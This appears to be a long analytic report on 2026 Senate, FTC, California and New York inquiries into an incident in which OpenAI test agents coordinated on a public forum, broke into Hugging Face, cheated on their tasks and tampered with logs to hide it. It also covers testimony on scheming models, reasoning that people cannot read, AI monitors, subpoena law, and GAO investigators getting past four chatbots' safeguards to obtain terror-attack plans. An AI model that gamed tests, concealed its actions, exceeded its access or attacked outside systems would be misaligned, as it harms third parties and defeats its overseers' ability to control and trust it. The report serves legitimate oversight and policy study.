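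Blumenthal suspected that there had been many incidents. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list. He also had new evidence from researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June and had cut off the agents' access. If they were right, the company had seen its agents organise themselves on a public website before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and its August report was far from complete.

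Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the company's board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first announcement of the incident that the committee was overseeing the review.

According to MeriTalk, Hawley's six-page letter asked for a description of the test environment, the name of every model involved, a complete timeline and an explanation of why the tests had continued after the early signs. He also asked about the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which METR had not been able to examine. He requested documents including source code, logs, internal communications, training materials and the agreements governing the outside reviewers' work. Mother Jones reported that he also asked about every earlier case since the company's founding in which its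 agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and carried on, which he called reckless. METR's assessment, which he cited, does not establish this, because METR did not determine when the company became aware of the agents' conduct. OpenAI's own report supports him better, since it shows that some employees knew a good deal by 27 June. But recklessness usually means understanding a danger and accepting it, and OpenAI said that its leaders had not understood the danger. Hawley asked for internal messages, which would show whether that was true.

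He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the research model, which was at least partly right, given the cut that METR had pointed out. He objected too that the reviewers could not question the model. OpenAI could reply that it had restricted access for safety, although it might have been able to give the reviewers secure access.

OpenAI responded to the senators through the press. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quoted a spokesperson, Nate Evans, as saying, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened". He called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI. In the statement as printed, he did not say whether the company would answer Hawley's questions or hand over the documents.

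OpenAI could reasonably claim to be open. It had let outsiders read agents' raw reasoning and had published an embarrassing timeline without any legal order. On the day of Hawley's letter, it also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, which would include written notice whenever a model got around security controls, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI decided what to disclose and who could inspect it, and Congress had no way to check what the company had left out.

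### How extinction entered the inquiry

On 8 September, the day before Hawley signed his letter, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. As Kapko reported, he wrote on social media that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years.

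Hawley cited these warnings in his letter the next day. If he had written a week earlier, he might well have announced an inquiry into Hugging Face alone. His June article on AI, *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026), concentrated on jobs, data centres and safety.

Press accounts differ on what prompted the investigation. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that Hawley was acting in light of the researchers' concerns. But in the letter, as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the incident as his reason. The letter's contents fit the second explanation better, since its 16 questions, according to Axios, concerned the incident and the company's response to it. The researchers' warnings broadened the investigation's subject and brought it much more attention,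 but they seem to have had little effect on what Hawley requested.

That was a missed opportunity, because Coxon had made a claim about what people inside the companies believe, and OpenAI has records that bear on it. Hawley could have asked for internal estimates of the chance of losing control of a model, or for any warnings staff had sent to managers and the managers' replies. Nothing in MeriTalk's summary of the letter suggests that he asked for either, though his request for communications about the incident might incidentally produce some of this material.

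That week, Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House. Sanders's response to the warnings was much more drastic than Hawley's, since he proposed to act before any investigation had finished. He also invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September with a researcher who had investigated the July incident.

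The passages that reporters quoted from Senator Josh Hawley's letter do not explain why a subcommittee on disaster management should investigate a software company. The simplest explanation is that he chaired the subcommittee and could open an inquiry without asking anybody. He had used another panel in the same way in 2025, when he chaired the crime subcommittee. His office presented that inquiry, which concerned chatbots, as a search for possible "criminal harms to children", which suited the panel's remit.

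He needed a possible disaster for the disaster subcommittee to investigate, and his questions about attacks on infrastructure supplied one. Those questions also shifted the inquiry's focus away from extinction, and the hearing three weeks later had a similar emphasis.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley called the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He said he had invited Altman, who had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman had testified to the Senate in 2023, when he was asking for regulation. In his absence, senators could not ask him about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, and none of the five witnesses spoke for OpenAI.

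Chris Painter, the president of METR, came closest to giving evidence about the incident itself. He told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, fewer than the tens of thousands in METR's written report. He said the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it, including by interfering with logs. He called the Hugging Face break-in "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious effort.

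Painter said that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems instead. METR had the same problem in its own review, where it needed one of the models under investigation to read the evidence. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what the models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave.

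Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal. He said models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring and controlling them, and called the recent incidents "our warning shots". He recommended independent tests throughout a model's development, closer monitoring during training and use, and a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to inspection.

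Hobbhahn also expected that the leading companies might fully automate AI research within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". This part of the hearing came closest to existential risk. A company that automates its research has fewer people checking each new model, so a tendency to deceive could pass from one model to the next before anybody noticed. Casar's group had raised a similar danger in August by asking which of OpenAI's internal systems, if compromised, would let models influence the training or safety tests of their successors. Kokotajlo's scenario was a forecast, and the July incident could not show how likely it was.

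The fourth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, returned to present dangers. He said AI had not so far produced new ways to attack industrial equipment but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that ran the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed the default passwords.

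Gaudette added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. He asked for better rules on sharing information and a clearer federal contact for companies under attack. His evidence was well suited to a subcommittee on disaster management, but it concerned a person using AI as a tool, and ordinary security had been enough to stop the attacker.

### Who should pay

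Hawley spent much of the hearing on liability. He told the witnesses that American law already had a suitable principle, "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he wanted AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers, a position that put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

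Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing law might cover some cases. A victim might sue for negligence or over a defective product, and governments could use laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law was harder to apply because it usually depends on a person's intent, and an agent can break into a computer without anyone intending it. For cases where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care.

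Under a negligence rule, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had behaved reasonably, and the staff's advice on 27 June would be central evidence. Strict liability would make that question much less important, because OpenAI would owe compensation for the damage its agents had done, and nobody would need its internal messages to prove fault. But Ohm's proposal would probably not cover the Hugging Face break-in unless Congress counted a platform for sharing code as critical infrastructure.

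Hawley's comparison with manufacturers also has a weakness. The model that did most of the damage was never for sale, so lawyers could dispute whether it was a product. A rule for AI agents would have to cover testing and training as well as sales.

The courts may address some of these questions before Congress does. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's law against unauthorised computer access. It asked for an order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, but not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach had been serious.

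Liability might also reduce the risk of extinction. A developer that has to pay for every small escape has a reason to contain its agents better before it builds more capable ones. This works only if victims find out who attacked them. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, worried that companies never report many incidents. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It might have taken much longer to find out if OpenAI had not followed up on the alert of 19 July.

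Kim also argued that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure. Blumenthal scorned a White House safety pledge described as "morally binding", because a company could decide it no longer felt bound.

### China and a pause

Several senators worried about losing ground to China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw the country as "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would hurt American companies if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a halt. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

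Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted the premise. He asked whether a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would really let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He had a good point about control, since Chinese leaders have their own strong reasons to keep agents obedient, and an American safety rule would not necessarily benefit China. But a government can want obedient agents and still build more powerful ones as fast as possible, so his argument does not show that China would accept a pause.

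Peters and Ernst mainly objected to a slowdown such as the one in Sanders's bill. Their objection is weaker against the witnesses' proposals. Independent tests, incident reports and liability would cost American companies some money and delay them somewhat, but would not require anyone to stop. Catching an escape early may even save a company time, since OpenAI had to shut down the research model and rebuild some of its systems after July.

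### Whether people can still read a model's reasoning

Gallego also asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a way that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He explained that a year earlier, researchers studying one of OpenAI's models had found that its written reasoning was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand it.

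Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system. Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train another model to translate, but he thought this would be "very brittle", presumably because people would have to trust a translation they could not check.

People can still partly understand models' written reasoning. METR's reviewers learned most of what they knew about the agents' motives from it, and much of it was in ordinary English. Several agents wrote with obvious excitement about finding the message board, and others recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before joining in. But many passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the reviewers could not understand some at all. In July 2026 the reasoning was still clear enough to explain the attack afterwards, but nobody at OpenAI read it in time to prevent it. In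 its August report, OpenAI promised to monitor models' reasoning more widely.

Hobbhahn's answer is also a reason for investigators not to wait, because a committee could obtain every log of a future incident and still be unable to explain why it happened.

### The deadline

Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley's deadline for OpenAI was the following day. It is unclear whether the company met it, what it supplied, or whether Hawley followed up with a subpoena or a report. Mother Jones had called full compliance unlikely, given how OpenAI had treated Casar's request, and described the investigation as a mild concession to public anger.

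OpenAI could not usefully answer Hawley by citing its August report, the way it had cited other published material in its reply to Casar. The Next Web observed that the company had already told the public most of what happened, and that the questions still worth asking were why the tests restarted in July, who approved this, and what anyone did about the warning in late May. OpenAI had given the dates of those decisions but had not named the people who made them.

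## What a subpoena could obtain from an AI company

A committee could probably use a subpoena to find out who approved the restart of OpenAI's tests in July 2026, because someone likely gave that approval in a message or a meeting. Nearly all of an AI company's records are documents that Congress can demand.

The Congressional Research Service reprints a 1998 House subpoena to the Teamsters, a trade union, as a model for congressional staff. The subpoena defined a document as "written, recorded, or graphic matter of any nature whatsoever", including emails, drafts, estimates and electronic recordings. The union also had to produce records that other people held for it or that it had a right to obtain. Under the same wording, OpenAI could not withhold logs on the grounds that they were stored on a cloud provider's servers, presumably even if those servers were abroad.

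| Material | Can a committee compel it? | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and board papers | Yes, as documents | Lawyers' communications; how many people's accounts to search |
| Incident logs and agent transcripts | Yes, as documents | Volume; other companies' data; details useful to hackers |
| Safety test results | Yes, if they exist | Trade secrets; dangerous details; classified government tests |
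| Training records | Yes, as documents | Trade secrets; volume |
| Model weights | Probably, as electronic records | Relevance; commercial value; risk of theft |
| Sworn testimony | Yes, from people in the United States | The right not to incriminate oneself; which employees to call |
| Written answers | Not clearly, though a witness can face the same questions | Vague or incomplete replies |

Investigators routinely demand board papers. The House subpoenaed the minutes of the Teamsters' boards and standing committees, and the reports prepared for each meeting. The equivalent papers from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would show when its members learned of the break-in, a question Blumenthal asked in September.

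A company can object under the Fourth Amendment that a demand is unreasonably broad, but this rarely succeeds. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court accepted a congressional subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation on a given subject. The justices reasoned that the committee could not have known beforehand exactly which records the organisation kept. Senators investigating an AI company would also not know exactly which records it keeps.

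To find out whether OpenAI's research model learned to use message boards during training, a committee would need the rules for rewarding the model and the training data from the weeks when the first board was in use.

Whether a subpoena could obtain a model's weights is less clear. They are computer files, so a broad definition of a document seems to include them, but no court appears to have ruled on this. A committee would learn little from reading billions of numbers, and would need suitable hardware and software to run the model. Holding the weights would also create a security risk, because anyone who copied them from a Senate office could run the model with the same equipment.

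OpenAI's lawyers could also cite a 1974 decision in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Senate subpoena to President Nixon for the Watergate tapes. The court ruled this way partly because lawmakers seldom need "the most precise evidence" to write a law. That case concerned a president's privilege, which a company doesn't have, but a judge might still ask why senators needed the model itself.

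Hawley's 16 questions to OpenAI mostly called for explanations, which the company would have to write. A committee that got poor written answers could put the same questions to a witness under oath. It should choose the witness carefully, because Altman might not know why staff let the tests continue on 27 June, but the staff on call that day would.

### Existing records and new tests

According to the Congressional Research Service, committees can subpoena testimony and documents. A subpoena can therefore obtain existing records and what witnesses know, but it can't alone make a company run a test or otherwise find out anything new.

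The Teamsters subpoena shows how much a demand for records can require. If the union kept information on a computer, it had to give investigators enough detail to copy it into a readable form. It also had to state whether it had an existing program that could print the records, but the instructions did not require it to write one. If it failed to locate records by the deadline but found them later, it had to hand them over. On similar terms, OpenAI would have to give a committee its logs and any analysis it had already done, but would not have to analyse the logs further or let the committee's experts use the research model.

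A subpoena cannot obtain the results of a test that nobody has run, which is a serious gap in an inquiry into future dangers. Logs can show what the agents did in July, but somebody would have to run the model again to learn whether they would behave the same way with solvable exercises or closer monitoring. The gap also gives a company a reason not to run such tests, since the results could be subpoenaed. If a test was never run, a committee can only ask witnesses under oath whether anyone proposed it and who turned it down.

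The committee could get around the problem in several ways. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the parties settle the vast majority of congressional investigations by negotiation. A company that fears a demand for its weights might agree to run tests designed by the committee's experts. Senators could also ask GAO to test models that are already on sale. To go further, they would need a law like the one that let the Three Mile Island commission order an inspection of the plant. The testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have set up regular testing by the Department of Energy.

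### Lawyers' communications

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. After an accident, a company's lawyers often direct the internal investigation, partly so that the privilege will cover interviews and draft findings. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. An engineer who told a lawyer about the alert of 27 June could keep that conversation private but would still have to answer a committee's questions about the alert.

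Congress has long maintained that judges created attorney-client privilege and that committees can therefore ignore it. Co-Equal (2019), a nonprofit that advises Congress on oversight, notes that a committee may reject a claim of privilege even if a court would uphold it. The Supreme Court cast doubt on Congress's position in *Trump v. Mazars*, where Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep such privileges. In *House Rules*, Rapallo (2022) called the remark surprising, because Trump had not relied on attorney-client privilege and the Court had never placed it above Congress's power to set its own procedures.

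The appeals court that upheld Peter Navarro's conviction in July 2026 repeated the remark. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) presents this as helpful to companies, the law firm's clients, but concedes that neither court needed the remark to decide its case. No federal appeals court has settled the question.

Committees usually honour the privilege or bargain over it. They consider how relevant the papers are, whether the information is available elsewhere and how cooperative the witness has been. During the Whitewater investigation in the 1990s, Bill and Hillary Clinton gave a Senate committee notes of a meeting with lawyers after the committee agreed that this would not waive the privilege.

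OpenAI would want similar terms, because the plaintiffs suing it in California could argue that papers it gave senators voluntarily were no longer privileged. To guard against this, King & Spalding advises companies to keep a record showing that Congress compelled them to produce documents. A company facing lawsuits may therefore prefer a subpoena to a request.

Even a successful claim of privilege reveals some information about the withheld documents. The Teamsters had to list the date, author, recipient and general subject of every document they withheld as privileged. A similar list of OpenAI's messages to its lawyers in late June could show who was already worried.

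### Trade secrets and free speech

Trade secrets justify handling subpoenaed documents carefully, but not refusing to provide them. Companies and officials sometimes cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The Congressional Research Service found no sign in the act's history that Congress meant the act to apply to Congress. Courts have also held that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding information from Congress, because giving a document to a committee is not public disclosure.

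Companies reasonably worry that the committee will disclose what they hand over. If a senator read out OpenAI's training methods at a hearing, the Speech or Debate Clause would prevent the company from suing the senator. To address this, committees can offer to read papers at the company's offices, accept redactions or agree to keep them confidential.

An AI company might also argue that the First Amendment protects its decisions about what a model should write. Courts weigh such claims against Congress's need for the information, and the Supreme Court has never used the First Amendment to invalidate a congressional subpoena. Members of Congress have sometimes been more sympathetic. In 1971 the broadcaster CBS refused to give a House subcommittee unused footage from *The Selling of the Pentagon*, a documentary that critics said CBS had edited deceptively. The full committee voted 25 to 13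 for contempt, but the House sent the matter back to committee after several members warned that a contempt citation would intimidate the press. A demand for a chatbot's rules on political topics might meet similar resistance, but members would probably have little sympathy for a claim that logs of a break-in are protected speech.

### Witnesses who might incriminate themselves

Altman and OpenAI's employees can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but the company has no such right and would have to produce its records even if they incriminated its managers. Arnold & Porter's *Congressional Witnesses Must Appear To Invoke the Fifth* (2026) explains, in its account of the de la Torre ruling, that an employee must appear to invoke the Fifth Amendment. Innocent people can also invoke it if they reasonably fear that prosecutors could use their answers against them.

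The Fifth Amendment doesn't protect the contents of private notes that someone wrote voluntarily, but handing over the notes may itself prove that they exist and belong to that person. If that fact would be incriminating, the person may be able to withhold them. This argument fails if the committee already knows that the notes exist and where they are, so its staff should check the company's messages for mentions of private notes before requesting them.

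A committee with enough votes can ask a court to grant a witness immunity and order the witness to testify. It must notify the attorney general ten days before asking, and the attorney general can delay the order by another 20 days. Prosecutors cannot then use the testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, against the witness. Immunity would therefore be better suited to an engineer who knows why the tests continued than to an executive whom prosecutors might want to charge.

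### Users' messages, classified information and foreign witnesses

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a stronger obstacle than trade secrecy. It generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents, and it has no explicit exception for congressional subpoenas. Lawyers could dispute whether it covers conversations with a chatbot. The act should matter little to the Hugging Face inquiry, because OpenAI's agents were writing to each other in the company's own tests. In an inquiry into harm to chatbot users, a committee could ask the users for consent or accept records without names or message contents.

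A company can't classify its own documents, because the president's order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. But a federal agency that tests a model may classify the results. The Congressional Research Service concludes that classification alone is probably not a legal ground for refusing Congress. In practice, the executive branch claims final authority to decide whether a member needs to see classified information, and committee staff need security clearances. A committee may have to request the results from the agency instead of the company and read them in a secure government room.

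Export controls restrict sending some technology abroad or showing it to foreign nationals. They do not prevent a company from giving a file to American committee staff in Washington, although the committee would have to check the nationality of anyone it hired to examine it.

Witnesses who are abroad can generally ignore a congressional subpoena. House rules limit subpoena power to people and organisations "within the United States". An employee in OpenAI's London office could therefore decline to testify, though the company would still have to produce emails it controls. Congress gave 12 of the 22 special investigations listed by the Congressional Research Service authority to seek evidence in other countries, most recently in 1998. Investigators with this authority can more easily obtain foreign cooperation, but they can't force it.

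### Keeping dangerous details private

Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to release its logs to the public, which would be risky without careful redaction. In his letter, Casar noted that the models had found previously unknown software flaws and asked whether anyone had told the software's maintainers. The logs could contain working instructions for exploiting a flaw that hasn't been fixed, or passwords and customer data from Hugging Face.

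Committees can deal with this by taking evidence in private. Senate rules allow a committee to vote to close a hearing when it would reveal matters such as national defence secrets and some confidential business information. Staff can then publish a version of the evidence that describes what the agents did but leaves out the commands. They can release more about a software flaw after the software's maintainers have fixed it.

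Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon need to stay secret longer, because nobody can quickly fix the human body's vulnerability to a disease. A committee might publish the overall results of these tests and who reviewed them, but keep the questions and the model's answers secret.

Outsiders can't check findings that rest on secret evidence. A committee can reduce this problem by giving the minority's staff the same material. The Teamsters had to deliver a second set of documents to the minority for this purpose.

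### Six of Casar's requests

Casar could not enforce his August letter, but six of his requests are useful test cases for what a committee could obtain by subpoena.

OpenAI would have to give the logs to the committee, which could then decide what to publish. If the company had deleted any, a subpoena like the one to the Teamsters would require it to identify them and explain what had happened to them.

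The task prompt and scoring incentives should be the easiest material to obtain, since the prompt is the text of the agents' instructions and the scoring rules are probably in a document or code. Casar complained in September that both August reports described the prompt and incentives without releasing them. The exact wording might explain why the agents expected a check on their methods.

A subpoena could obtain the model's risk classification. OpenAI has a framework for rating its models' risk, so there should be a dated record of the rating and who decided it. If nobody rated the research model, a witness might have to admit that under oath.

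OpenAI would have to produce any **count of past boundary violations** it had. Casar's examples of such violations included a model obtaining credentials that nobody had issued to it or changing its own permissions. If OpenAI had no count, the committee could obtain alerts, incident reports and engineers' messages, and its staff would have to count the violations themselves. Their figure would probably be too low, because violations that no one noticed would not have been reported.

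**What OpenAI still does not know.** A committee could obtain any internal list of open questions and ask witnesses what they had failed to establish. It could not order the company to investigate further, but testimony that nobody had checked an important point would be revealing, particularly after OpenAI told the press its investigation had been extensive.

A subpoena cannot produce commitments about the future. If senators asked an executive about AI that improves itself, he would have to describe the company's present plans truthfully, and they could compare his answer with budgets and board papers. He could still change the plans a month later without having lied. Congress would have to pass a law to bind the company.

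### Evidence from other organisations

Hugging Face could supply the best check on OpenAI's account because it has records from the servers the agents attacked. Investigators could compare the two companies' timelines and look for actions that OpenAI missed or left out. JFrog, whose software store was also taken over, could explain the flaws the agents used.

METR and Redwood could supply their notes, any transcripts they kept and the passages that OpenAI removed from their report. They may have promised OpenAI confidentiality, but a private promise does not normally excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena. Some organisations welcome what congressional staff call a "friendly subpoena", because it gives them legal cover to hand over material they could not volunteer. However, AI companies might stop inviting outside reviewers if the reviewers' notes regularly went to the Senate. A committee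 should therefore ask OpenAI first and go to the reviewers only for what it cannot get from the company.

OpenAI could also challenge a subpoena to METR or Hugging Face more easily than one to itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are more willing to hear an early challenge when a neutral third party holds the records. OpenAI would have to sue that third party rather than the senators. It might well lose, but the case could take up much of an investigation's remaining time.

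Casar's letter mentioned two other sources. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had identified a separate case in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services. The institute belongs to a foreign government, so Congress could only ask for its records.

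### Reading the logs

Even if a committee won every legal dispute over a subpoena, it might not understand the records it received. Reading a million lines of a log at one line per second would take one person about 35 eight-hour days. A company could comply fully with a subpoena and still hide an awkward alert by leaving it among ten million ordinary entries.

Expert staff are most valuable before the subpoena goes out. Lawyers who usually work with emails might ask for "all logs" and get a mass of files with no explanation of the codes in them. An engineer would ask which systems kept records, how long they kept them and whether the agents' written reasoning was stored separately. An engineer would also want the original files, because staff could search them and match them against Hugging Face's records.

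Staff could use an AI model to read the material, as METR's reviewers did, but they should choose one from a different developer and check samples of its work by hand. It would still make mistakes, but there is less obvious reason to expect it to share the tendencies of the models under investigation.

Committees can bring in these people temporarily, either by hiring them as outside consultants under a 1970 law or by borrowing them from federal agencies. Many of the people who best understand these systems have worked for AI companies or hope to, so a committee would need to ask about their financial interests before giving them the files.

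## October to December 2026: demands by other authorities and a new Senate majority

By the middle of October 2026, a state attorney general, a federal agency and a city council had each issued subpoenas to AI companies, while Hawley was still relying on a letter. Any of the three could go to court if a company refused to comply. None of their investigations was mainly about existential risk.

| Authority | Sent to | Legal basis | What it can demand | Subject |
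|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | OpenAI | State law on investigations by heads of departments | Documents, testimony and written answers | Cybersecurity incidents and risks |
| Federal Trade Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal Trade Commission Act | Documents, testimony and written answers | Possible violations of consumer protection law |
| New York City Council | SpaceXAI, after threats to three other companies | City charter | Testimony and documents | Risks to the city and proposed local laws |

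### California and the Federal Trade Commission

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served a subpoena on OpenAI in the week of Hawley's hearing. He had already announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the California Department of Justice described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company and its models. Bonta does not have to connect his investigation to possible legislation, as a senator does, but he does need a law that OpenAI may have broken, and his announcement did not name one. He said developers had a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", during testing as well as after release. If a court agreed, it would not be a defense that OpenAI had never sold the model that did most of the damage.

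OpenAI was more polite to Bonta than it had been to Hawley. Its spokesperson said the company looked forward to giving him information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A company facing a possible court order has good reason to sound cooperative. Prosecutors usually keep such information private until they sue or settle, so the public may not see any of it for a long time.

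On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic "civil investigative demands", its version of a subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed this. The agency had begun its investigation in the summer. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency sought marketing materials, planned to question the companies' top executives and would later send demands to other organisations.

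A civil investigative demand can require a company to answer questions in writing, but it is unclear whether a congressional subpoena can. The FTC could therefore make OpenAI answer many of the questions in Hawley's letter, as long as they concerned unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case if a company told customers that its agents stayed within set limits while its records showed otherwise, but the agency has much less reason to ask about human extinction.

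The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget thought more interested in American leadership of the industry than in regulating it, so he may not press the companies very hard. The evidence could still be useful to Congress, because the FTC Act allows the agency to give such material to a congressional committee if it notifies the company. A committee could then read OpenAI's records without subpoenaing the company.

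### The New York City Council

The New York City Council was a less likely investigator because it rarely uses its subpoena power. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported in August that Menin, the council's speaker, had issued none in her first eight months. A month later she called all 51 members to a hearing on AI.

The Council can investigate only matters that concern the city, according to Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento*. Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) reported that the Council justified the hearing by citing the AI companies' large presence in New York. This is a weaker local connection than the Cambridge council had in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build its laboratory in the city. But New York's council was also considering ten AI bills, and it could reasonably say it needed evidence to decide on them.

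Meta agreed to attend. Menin said, in a CNBC report republished by Ya Libnan (2026), that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed only after she threatened them with subpoenas. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the chatbot Grok, still had not agreed, so on 28 September Menin subpoenaed Musk or a representative.

The Council's hearing on 5 October lasted nearly ten hours. No one from OpenAI had appeared at Hawley's hearing five days earlier, but Morgan Dwyer, the company's head of policy development and operations, testified under oath at this one. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, told the Council he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction.

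Menin concluded that none of the four companies could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called their answers "troubling at best". No witness could honestly have given her a reliable number, but she could have asked for any estimates the companies had made internally.

She also asked the witnesses to commit under oath not to release a model that had failed an internal or outside test, according to ABC Color's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo de Nueva York sobre los riesgos* (2026). Sworn promises about future releases would be hard to enforce. One of the bills would require outside validation and fine companies $25,000 each time they deployed a system without it, a negligible amount for a large AI company.

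SpaceXAI sent nobody to the October hearing. The Council gave formal notice that it would go to the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court. SpaceX then asked for a meeting and agreed to testify. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* previewed the new hearing, where councillors planned to ask about privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protection. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs director, appeared by video on 16 October, 18 days after the subpoena.

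Menin called Castillo Madrid's testimony "not credible", according to EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*. The main disputes were over sexualised images made with Grok and the dismissal of a former employee, Devin Kim, which Castillo Madrid avoided discussing. The threat of a court case had quickly produced a witness but little information. Backpage resisted the Senate for far longer, probably because it had incriminating emails to protect, and a company risks much more by handing over its files than by sending a government affairs director to a hearing.

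### GAO tests four chatbots

GAO, Congress's audit agency, had meanwhile been gathering evidence without asking the companies for anything. In the spring of 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan terrorist attacks. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the work as ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Neither she nor GAO could make the companies hand over records.

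The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, so each chatbot had only one test.

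All four chatbots applied safeguards, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around them every time and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours. They assembled plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, then consulted experts. GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable, although some contained mistakes. For safety, it withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*) that staff had debated whether to publish the research.

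GAO acknowledged that the details were not new and that many were online. It thought the chatbots mainly saved time, because plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours. They also raised ideas that basic research would not readily have found. But GAO did not measure how long the same work would take without AI. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic objected that without such a baseline, GAO could not measure "uplift", the help a user gets from the tool beyond what they already have.

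This is the most serious objection to the study. The investigators were experienced and added their own knowledge to the plans, so the tests do not show how much the chatbots would have helped a beginner. GAO could have given a second group the same task with only a search engine. It did accept Anthropic's points that the tests covered a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots.

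All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI acknowledged that three of ChatGPT's responses had fallen short of its policies, and said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced them. Those refusals are encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because GAO had tried the prompts on an older model, and a determined attacker would write new ones for Astra. Google also pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.

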